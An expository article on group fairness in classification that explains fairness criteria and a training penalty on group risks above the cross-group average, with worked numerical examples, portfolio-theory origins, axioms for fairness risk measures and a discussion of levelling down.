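# Group fairness by penalising classifier risk above the average across groups

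## Group risk, average risk and the common fairness criteria

Group fairness is a branch of machine-learning research that studies how a classifier's decisions and mistakes affect different groups of people, such as women and men or ethnic groups. A classifier is a function that takes the recorded features of a case, such as an applicant's income and credit history, and returns a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". Developers usually choose a classifier for its accuracy over the whole population, but a classifier with good overall accuracy can still make far more mistakes on some groups than on others. One remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, and the penalty grows as a group's average loss rises above the average across groups. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) sets out the general form of this idea using tools from mathematical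 finance. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) extends it to problems with several categories and many groups.

The gaps between groups can be wide. British police forces use face-recognition software to search about 19 million custody images, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives test results for that software. When the database held a picture of the person, the software ranked the right match first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. When the person was not in the database and the match threshold was 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches but reduced correct identifications to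 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black subjects. Officers check every potential match by eye, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and the department has procured a replacement algorithm. The laboratory tested a finished product, so its figures do not show what caused the gaps. One possible cause is the usual way of training a classifier.

### Loss, risk and training

A loss is a number $\ell(y,\hat y)$ that expresses the cost of predicting $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss over the population,

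$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(Y,f(X))],$$

where $X$ stands for the features and $Y$ for the true label. Under the zero-one loss, risk is simply the error rate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that the best possible classifier for this loss predicts the positive label whenever its probability exceeds one half. Other costs move the threshold: a lender who loses five times as much on a bad loan as on a good customer turned away should lend only when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6.

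Nobody knows the population's distribution exactly, so the developer picks the classifier with the smallest average loss on $n$ labelled examples, $\frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i,f(x_i))$. This is empirical risk minimisation. Holland and Tanabe (2021) explain in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* that it relies on the training examples being independent draws from the population on which the classifier will later operate.

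The count of errors is hard to minimise by computer because a small change in the classifier's parameters usually leaves it unchanged but sometimes makes it jump. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a convex (bowl-shaped) function that stands in for the count and has no false minima. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, use the hinge loss. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and a score $h(x)$ whose sign gives the prediction, the hinge loss is $\max\{0,\,1-y\,h(x)\}$. For a person whose true label is $+1$, a score of 2 has a loss of 0, a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 although the prediction is right, and a score of $-1$ has a loss of 2. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) reviews the theory behind this substitution, which shows that, for suitable surrogates, a classifier whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum also has an error rate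 close to the minimum.

### The average hides the small group

Suppose now that the population divides into groups, and that group $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of it. The group risk $L_s(f)$ is the average loss of the classifier on members of that group. Williamson and Menon rewrite the ordinary risk as the mean of the group risks, weighted by group shares:

$$L(f)=\sum_s p_s\,L_s(f).$$

The same holds on the training sample, where each group's weight is its share $n_s/n$ of the examples. Ordinary training thus already minimises the weighted mean of the group risks, or average risk.

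A population of three groups will serve as the running example.

| Group | Share | Group risk | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.16 |

Under the zero-one loss, the classifier misclassifies 1,600 of every 10,000 people. Group C accounts for 1,000 of the people and 400 of the mistakes. Suppose a change to the classifier lowers A's risk from 0.10 to 0.08 and raises C's from 0.40 to 0.50. The new classifier makes 120 fewer mistakes in A and 100 more in C, so the average risk falls from 0.160 to 0.158, and the new classifier is better by the standard of ordinary training. The average weights every person equally and A has six times as many members as C, so a rise in C's risk raises the average only a sixth as much as an equal rise in A's.

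Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term "representation disparity" for this pattern of low average risk and high risk for some small group. In one of their examples, the task is to choose a single number $\theta$. Every member of one group has the value 1, every member of the other has the value $-1$, and each person's loss is the squared distance from $\theta$. If the groups are the same size, $\theta = 0$ minimises the average risk, and both group risks equal 1. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, the minimum moves to $\theta = 0.8$, where the majority's risk is 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24. Going back to 0 would make the group risks equal again but raise the average risk from 0.36 to 1.

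The disparity can also reinforce itself. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service whose users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, starting with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one group larger, retraining favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the other.

In plain empirical risk minimisation, a group's share of the sample determines both how much information the developer has about the group and how much weight the group's errors carry in the objective. Collecting more data from a small group therefore increases both. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) treats the two separately. A developer who sets the weights independently of the sample can oversample group C to learn more about it and still leave its weight at 0.1.

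### Four fairness criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of group fairness, and four of them recur in the literature on the penalty and alternatives to it. Below, $\hat Y$ is the classifier's decision, $Y$ is the true outcome, $G$ is the group, and the value 1 is the favourable outcome. Each equation must hold for every pair of groups $s$ and $t$.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example: a lender |
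|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid G=s)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=t)$ | approves 70% of applicants in each group |
| Equalised odds | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=s)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=t)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | approves, in each group, 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default |
| Equal opportunity | the same equation for $y=1$ only | approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, with no rule for the rest |
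| Equal error rates | $P(\hat Y\neq Y\mid G=s)=P(\hat Y\neq Y\mid G=t)$ | misjudges 15% of applicants in each group |

The probability $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1)$ is the true positive rate, and $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0)$ is the false positive rate. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups, while equal opportunity requires only the true positive rate to match. A common measure of equal opportunity is the EO-ratio, the lowest group true positive rate divided by the highest. For the police software at the 0.9 threshold, it is 0.87/0.98, or about 0.89. Dentcheva and Tian object that with more than two groups, this ratio leaves out every group between the lowest and the highest.

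*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity in response to two problems with demographic parity. Parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the approval rates match. It can also rule out a perfect classifier, which the two newer criteria always allow. For example, if 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a lender who predicted every outcome correctly would approve applicants at those rates and violate parity.

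A toy case in Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, brings out how the criteria differ. Three imaginary classifiers decide whether police should stop each of six pedestrians, three men and three women, on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. (Here the "positive" decision, a stop, is the unwelcome one.)

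| Classifier | Stopped: men / women | Armed but missed: men / women | Unarmed but stopped: men / women | All errors: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3/3, 2/3 | 0/2, 1/2 | 1/1, 1/1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| C2 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0/2, 1/2 | 0/1, 1/1 | 0/3, 2/3 |
| C3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/1, 1/1 | 2/3, 2/3 |

C2 satisfies demographic parity, yet it classifies every man correctly and two of the three women incorrectly. C3 meets all four criteria but misclassifies four of the six people. Replacing C2 with C3 would leave the women's error rate at two thirds and raise the men's from zero to the same level. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone. Zafar and colleagues instead fault C3 because it stops a woman but not a man whose recorded features are otherwise the same.

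The criteria can also conflict. If a fraction $b_s$ of group $s$ has the positive label, the group's error rate is $b_s$ times its false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) plus $(1-b_s)$ times its false positive rate. Suppose two groups both have a false negative rate of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.1, so equalised odds holds. If $b_s$ is 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other, their error rates are 0.18 and 0.15, so the criterion of equal error rates is not met. Zafar and colleagues also cite a stronger result, by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and co-authors. When the groups differ in $b_s$, no nontrivial classifier can equalise both false positive and false negative rates and also be equally well calibrated in every group, meaning that its predictions are equally trustworthy for every group.

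Equalising error rates has also been criticised. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report the objection that even the best possible classifier generally has unequal error rates when $b_s$ differs across groups, so enforcing equality makes some group's predictions worse than they need to be. They reply that the criterion draws attention to whom misclassification harms, and that publishing error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data. This is a good argument for measuring the gap in error rates, but a weaker one for closing it by any means available, as C3 illustrates.

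### Equal group risk

Williamson and Menon build on a criterion that covers several of these cases at once. In their Definition 1, a classifier is perfectly fair with respect to a loss $\ell$ if every group has the same risk:

$$L_s(f)=L_t(f)\quad\text{for all groups } s,t.$$

With the zero-one loss, this definition becomes equal error rates. It becomes equal opportunity when restricted to people whose true label is positive, and Williamson and Menon point out that Donini and colleagues had already used essentially that version in 2018. The definition allows any number of groups and any loss, including one that penalises false alarms more than misses. The running example is far from satisfying it, with group risks ranging from 0.10 to 0.40.

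The choice of loss matters more than is apparent from the formula, because training uses a surrogate loss. Suppose there are two groups of ten people. In the first, the classifier gets two people wrong, with a hinge loss of 2 each, and the other eight have zero loss. In the second, it gets everyone right, but with weak scores that give each person a hinge loss of 0.4. Both groups have a hinge risk of 0.4, so the classifier is perfectly fair by that measure, although the error rates are 20% and zero.

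Exact equality is an ideal, and a classifier that achieves it on the training sample may not do so on new people. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) repeats a warning by Martinez and colleagues that the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers for which no group's risk can fall unless another's rises, may contain no point of equal risk. In that case, for any classifier with equal group risks, some other classifier lowers at least one group's risk without raising any other's. Williamson and Menon therefore relax the requirement, asking that the group risks differ little, by some chosen measure of deviation, and that their average be low. The second condition counts against a classifier like C3, whose group risks are equal but high.

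### Where to intervene

A developer can reduce unfairness before, during or after training. Some methods reweight, resample or relabel the training examples before training. Others add constraints or penalty terms during training. Others adjust the trained model's output, for example by using a separate approval threshold for each group. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, found 123 that used methods before training, 212 during training and 56 after training, with 70 publications combining more than one approach.

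Hardt and colleagues chose the third approach, which doesn't require changing an existing training process. Zafar and colleagues respond that group-specific thresholds require the decision maker to know each person's group when making a decision, which privacy or anti-discrimination law may rule out. The penalty on above-average group risks belongs to the second approach. It needs group labels for the training examples to compute the group risks, but the finished classifier can run without group labels.

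## The penalty on group risks above the average

Williamson and Menon aim for group risks with a low average and a small spread. Minimising the average risk plus a measure of the spread can serve both aims. The upper semideviation is one such measure, based on how far group risks lie above the average, with every group below the average counted as zero.

### The formula

Write $\bar L(f)=\sum_s p_s L_s(f)$ for the average risk, and $(a)_+$ for the larger of $a$ and 0. The objective of order $q$, for any $q\ge 1$, is

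$$J_q(f)=\bar L(f)+\kappa\Big(\sum_s p_s\,\big(L_s(f)-\bar L(f)\big)_+^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The expression in large brackets, with its root, is the upper semideviation. At order 1 it is the average size of the excesses over the average risk, and at order 2 it is their root mean square. The penalty weight $\kappa$ sets how much the excesses count. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the ordinary training objective, and $\kappa$ is normally at most 1 because a larger value can reward the classifier for doing worse on a group that is already well served.

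In the running example the average risk is 0.16.

| Group | Share | Group risk | Excess over 0.16 | Share × excess | Share × excess² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.00048 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.00576 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 0.036 | 0.00624 |

The upper semideviation of order 1 is 0.036, so with $\kappa=1$ the objective is 0.196. At order 2 the semideviation is $\sqrt{0.00624}$, or about 0.079, and the objective is about 0.239. Squaring gives the large excess more influence, so group C's share of the sum rises from two thirds at order 1 to 92% at order 2. At order 10 the semideviation is about 0.19, and as the order grows it approaches 0.24, the largest excess.

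The penalty can reverse a choice that ordinary training would make. The earlier change that took A's risk to 0.08 and C's to 0.50 lowers the average risk by 0.002 but raises the order-1 semideviation from 0.036 to 0.0468. The change therefore increases the objective when $\kappa$ is above about 0.19. At order 2, it does so when $\kappa$ is above about 0.06.

A given $\kappa$ is a stronger penalty at order 2 than at order 1, so changing the order while keeping $\kappa$ fixed also changes the strength of the penalty. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, prove that the order-2 semideviation is always larger than the order-1 semideviation unless both are zero. In the running example, $\kappa=0.5$ at order 2 adds 0.039 to the objective, while $\kappa=1$ at order 1 adds 0.036.

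The root in the formula keeps the penalty in the same unit as the losses. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) explains that an objective can simply add a fairness measure to a measure of inefficiency because the two share a unit. Without the root, the order-2 penalty would be in squared units, and a lender who switched from counting losses in pounds to pence could end up with a different classifier.

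### From portfolios to groups

The formula comes from portfolio selection, where an investor weighs the expected return of an investment against its risk. Harry Markowitz's 1952 model measured risk by the variance of the return, which treats an unexpectedly good year as just as risky as an unexpectedly bad one. In 1959 Markowitz suggested using the semivariance instead, which counts only returns below the mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński write that it was used less partly because it was harder to compute. In 1991 Konno and Yamazaki replaced the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean in either direction. This turned the investor's problem into a linear program, which a computer could solve easily.

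In 1999, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński studied objectives of the form "mean return minus $\lambda$ times the semideviation" for orders 1 and 2. They extended the analysis to every whole-number order in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (2001). Investors want high returns, so the semideviation measures shortfalls below the mean, and the objective subtracts it. Since a classifier's losses should be low, its objective instead adds a semideviation that measures excesses above the mean.

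According to *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024), risk measures began as a way to work out the reserves that banks and insurers need against future losses, and later spread to engineering, defence planning, statistics and machine learning. To apply one to groups, we can treat the group as drawn at random, with probability equal to its share. Its risk is then a random quantity with a mean and a semideviation, like the return on a portfolio. Williamson and Menon made this connection in 2019.

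Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, use the same construction for systems of semi-independent units, such as the branches of a firm or the areas hit by a disaster. Each unit calculates its own risk, and a second risk measure combines the results. This approach suits units that cannot share confidential data, and Almen and Dentcheva also recommend it for allocating risk fairly. Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, apply it to classification, where the units are the categories the classifier must tell apart. They call the semideviation a "fairness term" because it prevents training from overlooking any one category. Their objective is the formula above, except that each unit's risk can be a risk measure instead of an average loss. This paper and its 2026 successor also apply the penalty to groups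 of people within each category.

The penalty uses the same mathematics as in finance but needs a different justification. An investor faces uncertainty because the same person could get a good or a bad outcome. In classification, the risks fall on different people, with members of group C facing a risk of 0.40 and members of A a risk of 0.10, so an investor's dislike of uncertainty doesn't justify the penalty. The justification must be that a group's excess risk is harmful in itself or unfair.

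### At order 1, "above the average" changes nothing

The upper semideviation seems to single out the groups that do badly. At order 1 this is an illusion, because it always equals half the mean absolute deviation. The proof takes two lines. Deviations from a weighted mean cancel out:

$$\sum_s p_s\,(L_s-\bar L)=0.$$

The groups above the average therefore contribute exactly as much, in total, as the groups below it, and each side makes up half of the sum of absolute deviations:

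$$\sum_s p_s\,(L_s-\bar L)_+=\tfrac12\sum_s p_s\,|L_s-\bar L|.$$

In the running example, the risks of groups B and C are above the average and contribute 0.012 and 0.024, which sum to 0.036. Group A's risk is below the average and contributes $0.6\times 0.06=0.036$. The penalty is therefore 0.036 whether it counts only the deviations above the average, only those below it, or half of every absolute deviation.

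The penalty term shrinks when the best-served group's risk rises. If A's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and nothing else changes, the order-1 semideviation falls from 0.036 to 0.0312. The average risk rises by more, from 0.160 to 0.172, so the whole objective still increases, from 0.196 to 0.2032 at $\kappa=1$.

The order-1 semideviation also doesn't depend on how the total excess is divided among the groups above the average. Suppose C's risk falls from 0.40 to 0.34 while B's rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The average risk stays at 0.16, and B and C now contribute 0.018 each, so the semideviation is still 0.036 even though the worst-off group is better off. At order 2 the semideviation falls from 0.079 to 0.066. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński found the same weakness in finance. One of their investments gains or loses 20 with equal probability. Another gains or loses 1,000 with probability 1% each, and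 otherwise yields nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and an order-1 semideviation of 10. They conclude that the order-1 model badly needs an additional tie-breaking rule, and suggest choosing the option with the smaller standard deviation. They consider the need much less pressing at order 2.

At higher orders, the semideviations above and below the average are no longer equal. In the running example, the order-2 semideviation is 0.079 above the average and 0.046 below it, because C's deviation above is large and falls on few people, while A's deviation below is small and spread over many. The choice to penalise groups above the average rather than below it therefore matters only at these higher orders.

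### Two groups

With two groups the formula becomes very simple. Let the shares be $p$ and $1-p$, and let the group with share $p$ have the higher risk. Its excess over the average is

$$L_1-\big(pL_1+(1-p)L_2\big)=(1-p)(L_1-L_2).$$

The other group is below the average and contributes nothing. Multiplying the excess by the share $p$ gives the order-1 semideviation:

$$p\,(1-p)\,|L_1-L_2|.$$

For two groups, the penalty is the product of the groups' shares times the absolute gap between their risks, a formula given in both of Dentcheva and Tian's papers. The product of the shares is at most a quarter, when the groups are the same size. With a 1% minority it is about 0.01, so a gap of 0.30 between the group risks adds only about 0.003 to the objective.

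The formula gives the same value whichever group has the higher risk. Suppose the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the group risks are 0.10 and 0.40. If the minority has the higher risk, it exceeds the average of 0.13 by 0.27, and the penalty is $0.1\times0.27=0.027$. If the majority has the higher risk, it exceeds the average of 0.37 by 0.03, and the penalty is $0.9\times0.03=0.027$.

At order $q$ the semideviation is $p^{1/q}(1-p)\,|L_1-L_2|$, where $p$ is the share of the worse-off group. When $q > 1$, the penalty for a given gap is no longer the same whichever group is worse off. In the same example, the order-2 penalty is 0.085 when the minority is worse off and 0.028 when the majority is, a threefold difference. Order 2 also protects very small groups more than order 1 does. For the 1% minority with a gap of 0.30, it raises the penalty from 0.003 to 0.030.

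### A different measure: gaps between pairs

Equation 6 in Dentcheva and Tian's 2026 paper extends the two-group formula to any number of groups by adding up the gaps between all pairs, each multiplied by the product of the two shares. The paper presents this sum as equal to the order-1 objective, which is wrong in general. The equality holds for two groups, provided that each pair counts once, but fails whenever some group's risk lies strictly between those of two others.

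The mistake lies in a single step. A group's deviation from the average is the weighted sum of its gaps to all the groups:

$$L_s-\bar L=\sum_t p_t\,(L_s-L_t).$$

The upper semideviation adds up these gaps, including the negative ones, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. Equation 6 instead sets each negative gap to zero before adding. For group B in the running example, the gap to A contributes $0.6\times0.10=0.06$ and the gap to C contributes $0.1\times(-0.20)=-0.02$, so B's true excess is 0.04. Equation 6 drops the negative gap and gives 0.06. Since B's share is 0.3, the sum over pairs is $0.3\times0.02=0.006$ too high.

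| Pair | Product of shares | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| A and C | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| B and C | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Sum | | | 0.042 |

The pairwise sum is therefore 0.042, while the upper semideviation is 0.036. The last line of equation 6 contains another error. Its sum runs over all $i\neq j$, so it counts each pair twice, as "A and B" and as "B and A", which doubles the total to 0.084. A developer who coded that line with $\kappa=1$ would in effect apply a penalty weight of 2 to the pairwise sum.

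The pairwise sum is half the Gini mean difference, a measure of spread equal to the expected gap between the risks of two groups drawn independently in proportion to their shares. (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński include the factor of one half in their definition, so they would call 0.042 the Gini mean difference.) Dividing 0.042 by the average risk of 0.16 gives 0.26, which is the Gini coefficient economists use for income inequality. The pairwise sum is never smaller than the order-1 semideviation, and it is never more than twice as large because the gap between two groups cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the average.

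The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. The shift of risk from C to B described above leaves the order-1 semideviation at 0.036 but lowers the pairwise sum from 0.042 to 0.0396. Someone who cares about the spread among the disadvantaged groups might therefore prefer the pairwise sum at order 1. But the pairwise sum is a different objective, and with three or more groups, a result for one measure is not evidence about the other.

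### Whose average?

The penalty compares each group's risk with a weighted average across groups, so groups with larger weights have more influence on that average. Dentcheva and Tian's 2025 paper allows weights based on shares of the sample or on prior knowledge of the population, and the developer can raise the weight of a category that deserves emphasis. In their experiments with handwritten digits, they gave every category the same weight.

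With share weights, a large majority's risk is never far above the average because it largely determines the average. A small group's risk can be far above it, but the excess counts only in proportion to the group's share. Foulds (2019) objects that another measure, subgroup fairness, gives less weight to small intersectional groups (those defined by several attributes at once, such as Black women). The same objection applies to the order-1 semideviation with share weights, as the 1% minority shows.

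Uniform weights give each group the same weight whatever its size. The running example then looks like this:

| | Share weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.160 | 0.233 |
| Excess of B | 0.040 | 0 |
| Excess of C | 0.240 | 0.167 |
| Upper semideviation, order 1 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Upper semideviation, order 2 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| Objective at order 1, κ = 1 | 0.196 | 0.289 |

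The average rises because C's weight in it increases from a tenth to a third. Although nothing about B has changed, its risk of 0.20 is now below the average, so the penalty falls entirely on C.

Uniform weights also change the first term of the objective, the average risk. It is no longer the population's error rate, because a mistake on a member of C counts six times as much as a mistake on a member of A. Even at $\kappa=0$, making five extra mistakes in A to avoid one in C would lower the objective. The change that helped A at C's expense lowered the ordinary training objective, but it would raise the uniform average from 0.233 to 0.260. Some of the penalty's apparent effect may therefore come from the weights, so a fair test of the penalty has to keep the weights fixed.

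Uniform weights and share weights can each be justified on principle. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* adopts the axiom that the identity of individuals should not affect how fair an outcome appears. Applied to groups, the axiom favours uniform weights. If groups A and C swapped risks, the order-1 semideviation would stay at 0.056 with uniform weights but rise from 0.036 to 0.054 with share weights.

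Share weights do not depend on how finely the developer divides the population. Suppose a data set records A as two groups of equal size, each with a risk of 0.10. With share weights, the objective is still 0.196. With uniform weights over the four groups, the average falls from 0.233 to 0.200 and the objective from 0.289 to 0.250, although every person faces the same risk as before. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when the categories are chosen for administrative convenience, as race and age bands often are. Uniform weights are easier to defend for a short list of groups that the developer has fixed in advance, for a reason other than the data.

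## Why the penalty weight is capped, and how it reweights groups

Williamson and Menon require any method for combining group risks to satisfy a list of properties. These properties imply that the penalty weight $\kappa$ can be at most 1, which prevents training from lowering its objective by harming a well-served group. They also allow the penalty to be described as a reweighting of the groups, which shows how much influence each group has on training.

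### Seven axioms

A risk aggregator is a function $R$ that combines the group risks into the single number that training minimises. The average risk is one aggregator, and the average plus the penalty is another. Williamson and Menon call an aggregator a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms, and their appendix gives a reason for each.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | The score of a blend of two lists of risks is at most the same blend of their scores | Otherwise, scoring groups separately and adding the results could give a lower total than scoring them together |
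| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying every risk by a positive number multiplies the score by that number | The unit of the loss should not affect the choice of classifier |
| Monotonicity | If no group's risk rises, the score does not rise | Lower risk for every group should not count as worse |
| Lower semicontinuity | The score never jumps upwards at the limit of a sequence of lists | Technical: it avoids problems with limits |
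| Translation invariance | Adding a constant to every risk adds the same constant to the score | The gaps, and so the unfairness, stay the same |
| Aversity | Unequal risks score higher than their average | Departures from equal risk should carry a cost |
| Law invariance | The score depends only on how large a share of the population faces each risk | The identity of a group should not matter |

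An aggregator that satisfies the first five axioms is a coherent risk measure, a concept from mathematical finance. The average plus $\kappa$ times the upper semideviation satisfies all seven axioms when $0 < \kappa \le 1$. At $\kappa=0$ it fails aversity because it is just the average.

As an example of convexity, take two groups of equal size and two classifiers, one with group risks of 0.1 and 0.3 and the other with 0.3 and 0.1. At order 1 with $\kappa=1$, each classifier scores 0.25. Averaging the two lists of risks gives 0.2 for both groups and a score of 0.20, which is below 0.25, as the axiom requires. Convexity applies to a fixed list of groups with fixed weights, so it does not prevent the earlier effect, where splitting group A in two lowered the objective under uniform weights.

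Translation invariance is more open to dispute. It treats risks of 0.01 and 0.05 as exactly as unfair as risks of 0.41 and 0.45, although in the first case one group faces five times the risk of the other. Someone who measures fairness by ratios would reject the axiom. Williamson and Menon write that relaxing any axiom except positive homogeneity causes problems, but they do not claim that their class contains every legitimate measure.

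### Risk as mean plus deviation

A theorem by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Williamson and Menon carry over to fairness, connects aggregators with measures of spread. Let $D$ be a convex, lower semicontinuous function that equals zero when all group risks are the same and is positive otherwise. Then

$$R(L)=\bar L+D(L)$$

is an aggregator that satisfies convexity, lower semicontinuity and aversity, and returns the common value when all risks are equal. Conversely, subtracting the average from any such aggregator gives a measure of spread of this kind. A developer can thus choose how to measure the gaps between groups and obtain a training objective by adding the average.

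The theorem also gives a test for monotonicity. The sum is monotone exactly when the deviation never exceeds the gap between the highest group risk and the average:

$$D(L)\le \max_s L_s-\bar L\quad\text{for every list of risks } L.$$

The running example, with an average risk of 0.16 and a highest risk of 0.40, shows why a monotone aggregator must pass this test. If every group's risk were raised to 0.40, the risks would all be equal and their aggregate would be 0.40. A monotone aggregator cannot give the original risks a higher score than that, so their deviation is at most 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24.

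For the converse, suppose that $R$ is also positively homogeneous and that a list's score is never more than its highest risk. If no entry of $L'$ is above the corresponding entry of $L$, every entry of $L'-L$ is zero or negative, so its score is at most zero. Convexity and homogeneity imply that the score of a sum is at most the sum of the scores. Hence $R(L')\le R(L)+R(L'-L)\le R(L)$.

The upper semideviation passes the test at every order. It is a kind of average of the groups' excesses, counting groups below the average risk as zero, so it cannot exceed the largest excess. Multiplying it by a $\kappa$ of at most 1 keeps it within the limit.

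### What happens above the cap

Differentiation shows how the cap works for each group. At order 1, let $a$ be the total share of the groups whose risk is above the average. Suppose group $t$ is below the average and its risk rises by a small amount $\delta$. The average rises by $p_t\delta$, which reduces the excess of every group above it by $p_t\delta$. Those groups have a total share of $a$, so the semideviation falls by $a\,p_t\delta$. For a group above the average, the same rise also adds $p_t\delta$ directly to the semideviation. The slopes of the objective are therefore

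$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial L_t}=\begin{cases}p_t\,(1-\kappa a) & \text{if } L_t<\bar L,\\[2pt] p_t\,\big(1+\kappa(1-a)\big) & \text{if } L_t>\bar L.\end{cases}$$

Unless all risks are equal, some group is below the average, so $a$ is less than 1. With $\kappa\le1$, both slopes are positive. The objective is continuous at the kink where a group's risk equals the average, so it keeps rising there.

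In the running example $a=0.4$, and group A's slope turns negative when $\kappa$ exceeds 2.5. At $\kappa=3$, the earlier rise in A's risk from 0.10 to 0.12 would lower the objective from 0.268 to 0.2656, even though A is worse off and nobody is better off.

The example also shows that a $\kappa$ slightly above 1 is not always harmful. At order 1, the worst case is when only the smallest group has a risk below the average, so the exact limit on $\kappa$ is $1/(1-p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share. This limit is 2 for two equal groups and 1.11 for the running example. It approaches 1 as the smallest group shrinks, so 1 is the highest cap that is safe for all possible group shares.

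### Why the standard deviation fails

The standard deviation is a more familiar measure of spread, but adding it to the average can break monotonicity. If two groups of equal size have risks of 0.1 and 0.3, their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the average plus twice the standard deviation is 0.4. If the first group's risk rises to 0.3, the average becomes 0.3 and the standard deviation zero, so the objective falls to 0.3. This objective fails the test above because, at the original risks, the deviation term is 0.2 but the highest risk is only 0.1 above the average. Monotonicity breaks because the standard deviation also penalises a group for being below the average.

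This aggregator is convex, because the standard deviation of a blend of two lists is never greater than the same blend of their standard deviations, but it is not monotone. In Remark 9 of their paper, Williamson and Menon correctly exclude it from their class but mistakenly write that it fails convexity. Royset includes the mean plus standard deviation among his convex risk measures and shows, with a similar counterexample, that it is not monotone.

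A convex aggregator applied to convex group risks gives a convex training problem if the aggregator is also monotone, but it may not otherwise. Suppose a classifier has one parameter $t$, the first group's risk is $t^2$, and the second group's risk is always 1. With equal shares, the average plus twice the standard deviation is $1.5-0.5\,t^2$ for $t$ between $-1$ and 1. This is largest at $t=0$, the best value for the first group, so training would move to $t=1$ or $t=-1$, where both groups have a risk of 1. The order-1 objective with $\kappa=1$ is $0.75+0.25\,t^2$ on the same range, which is smallest at $t=0$. This loss of convexity may be the source of the error in Remark 9.

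### Levelling down

Monotonicity is also relevant to a prominent objection to group fairness. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods achieve equality by levelling down. Suppose a screening system detects a larger share of cancers in one group than in another. A developer can equalise the rates by detecting more cancers in the second group or by missing more in the first, and fairness methods tend to do both. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to missing more cancers in the first group when doing so does not help the second.

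They trace the problem to measures that record only the gaps between groups and ignore how well off each group is. If a method can measure nothing but equality, it can pursue nothing else, whatever its designers believe about justice. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and give four reasons to reject levelling down:

- It needlessly harms the better-off group where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
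- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, undermines solidarity and adds to stigma.
- It falls short of the aims of equality law and of fairness research, and wastes an opportunity to address long-standing inequalities.
- It conflicts with many theories of justice, including prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and sufficientarianism, which aims for everyone to have enough.

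The penalised objective avoids pure levelling down. If one classifier gives every group at least as much risk as another, and some group more, its objective is strictly higher for any $\kappa$ from 0 to 1. A classifier that minimises the objective therefore lies on the Pareto frontier. In the earlier example of police stops, replacing classifier C2 with C3 only raised the men's error rate to match the women's. With equal shares and $\kappa=1$ at order 1, C2 scores 0.50 and C3 scores 0.67, so minimising the objective selects C2, whereas a strict rule of equal error rates would select C3.

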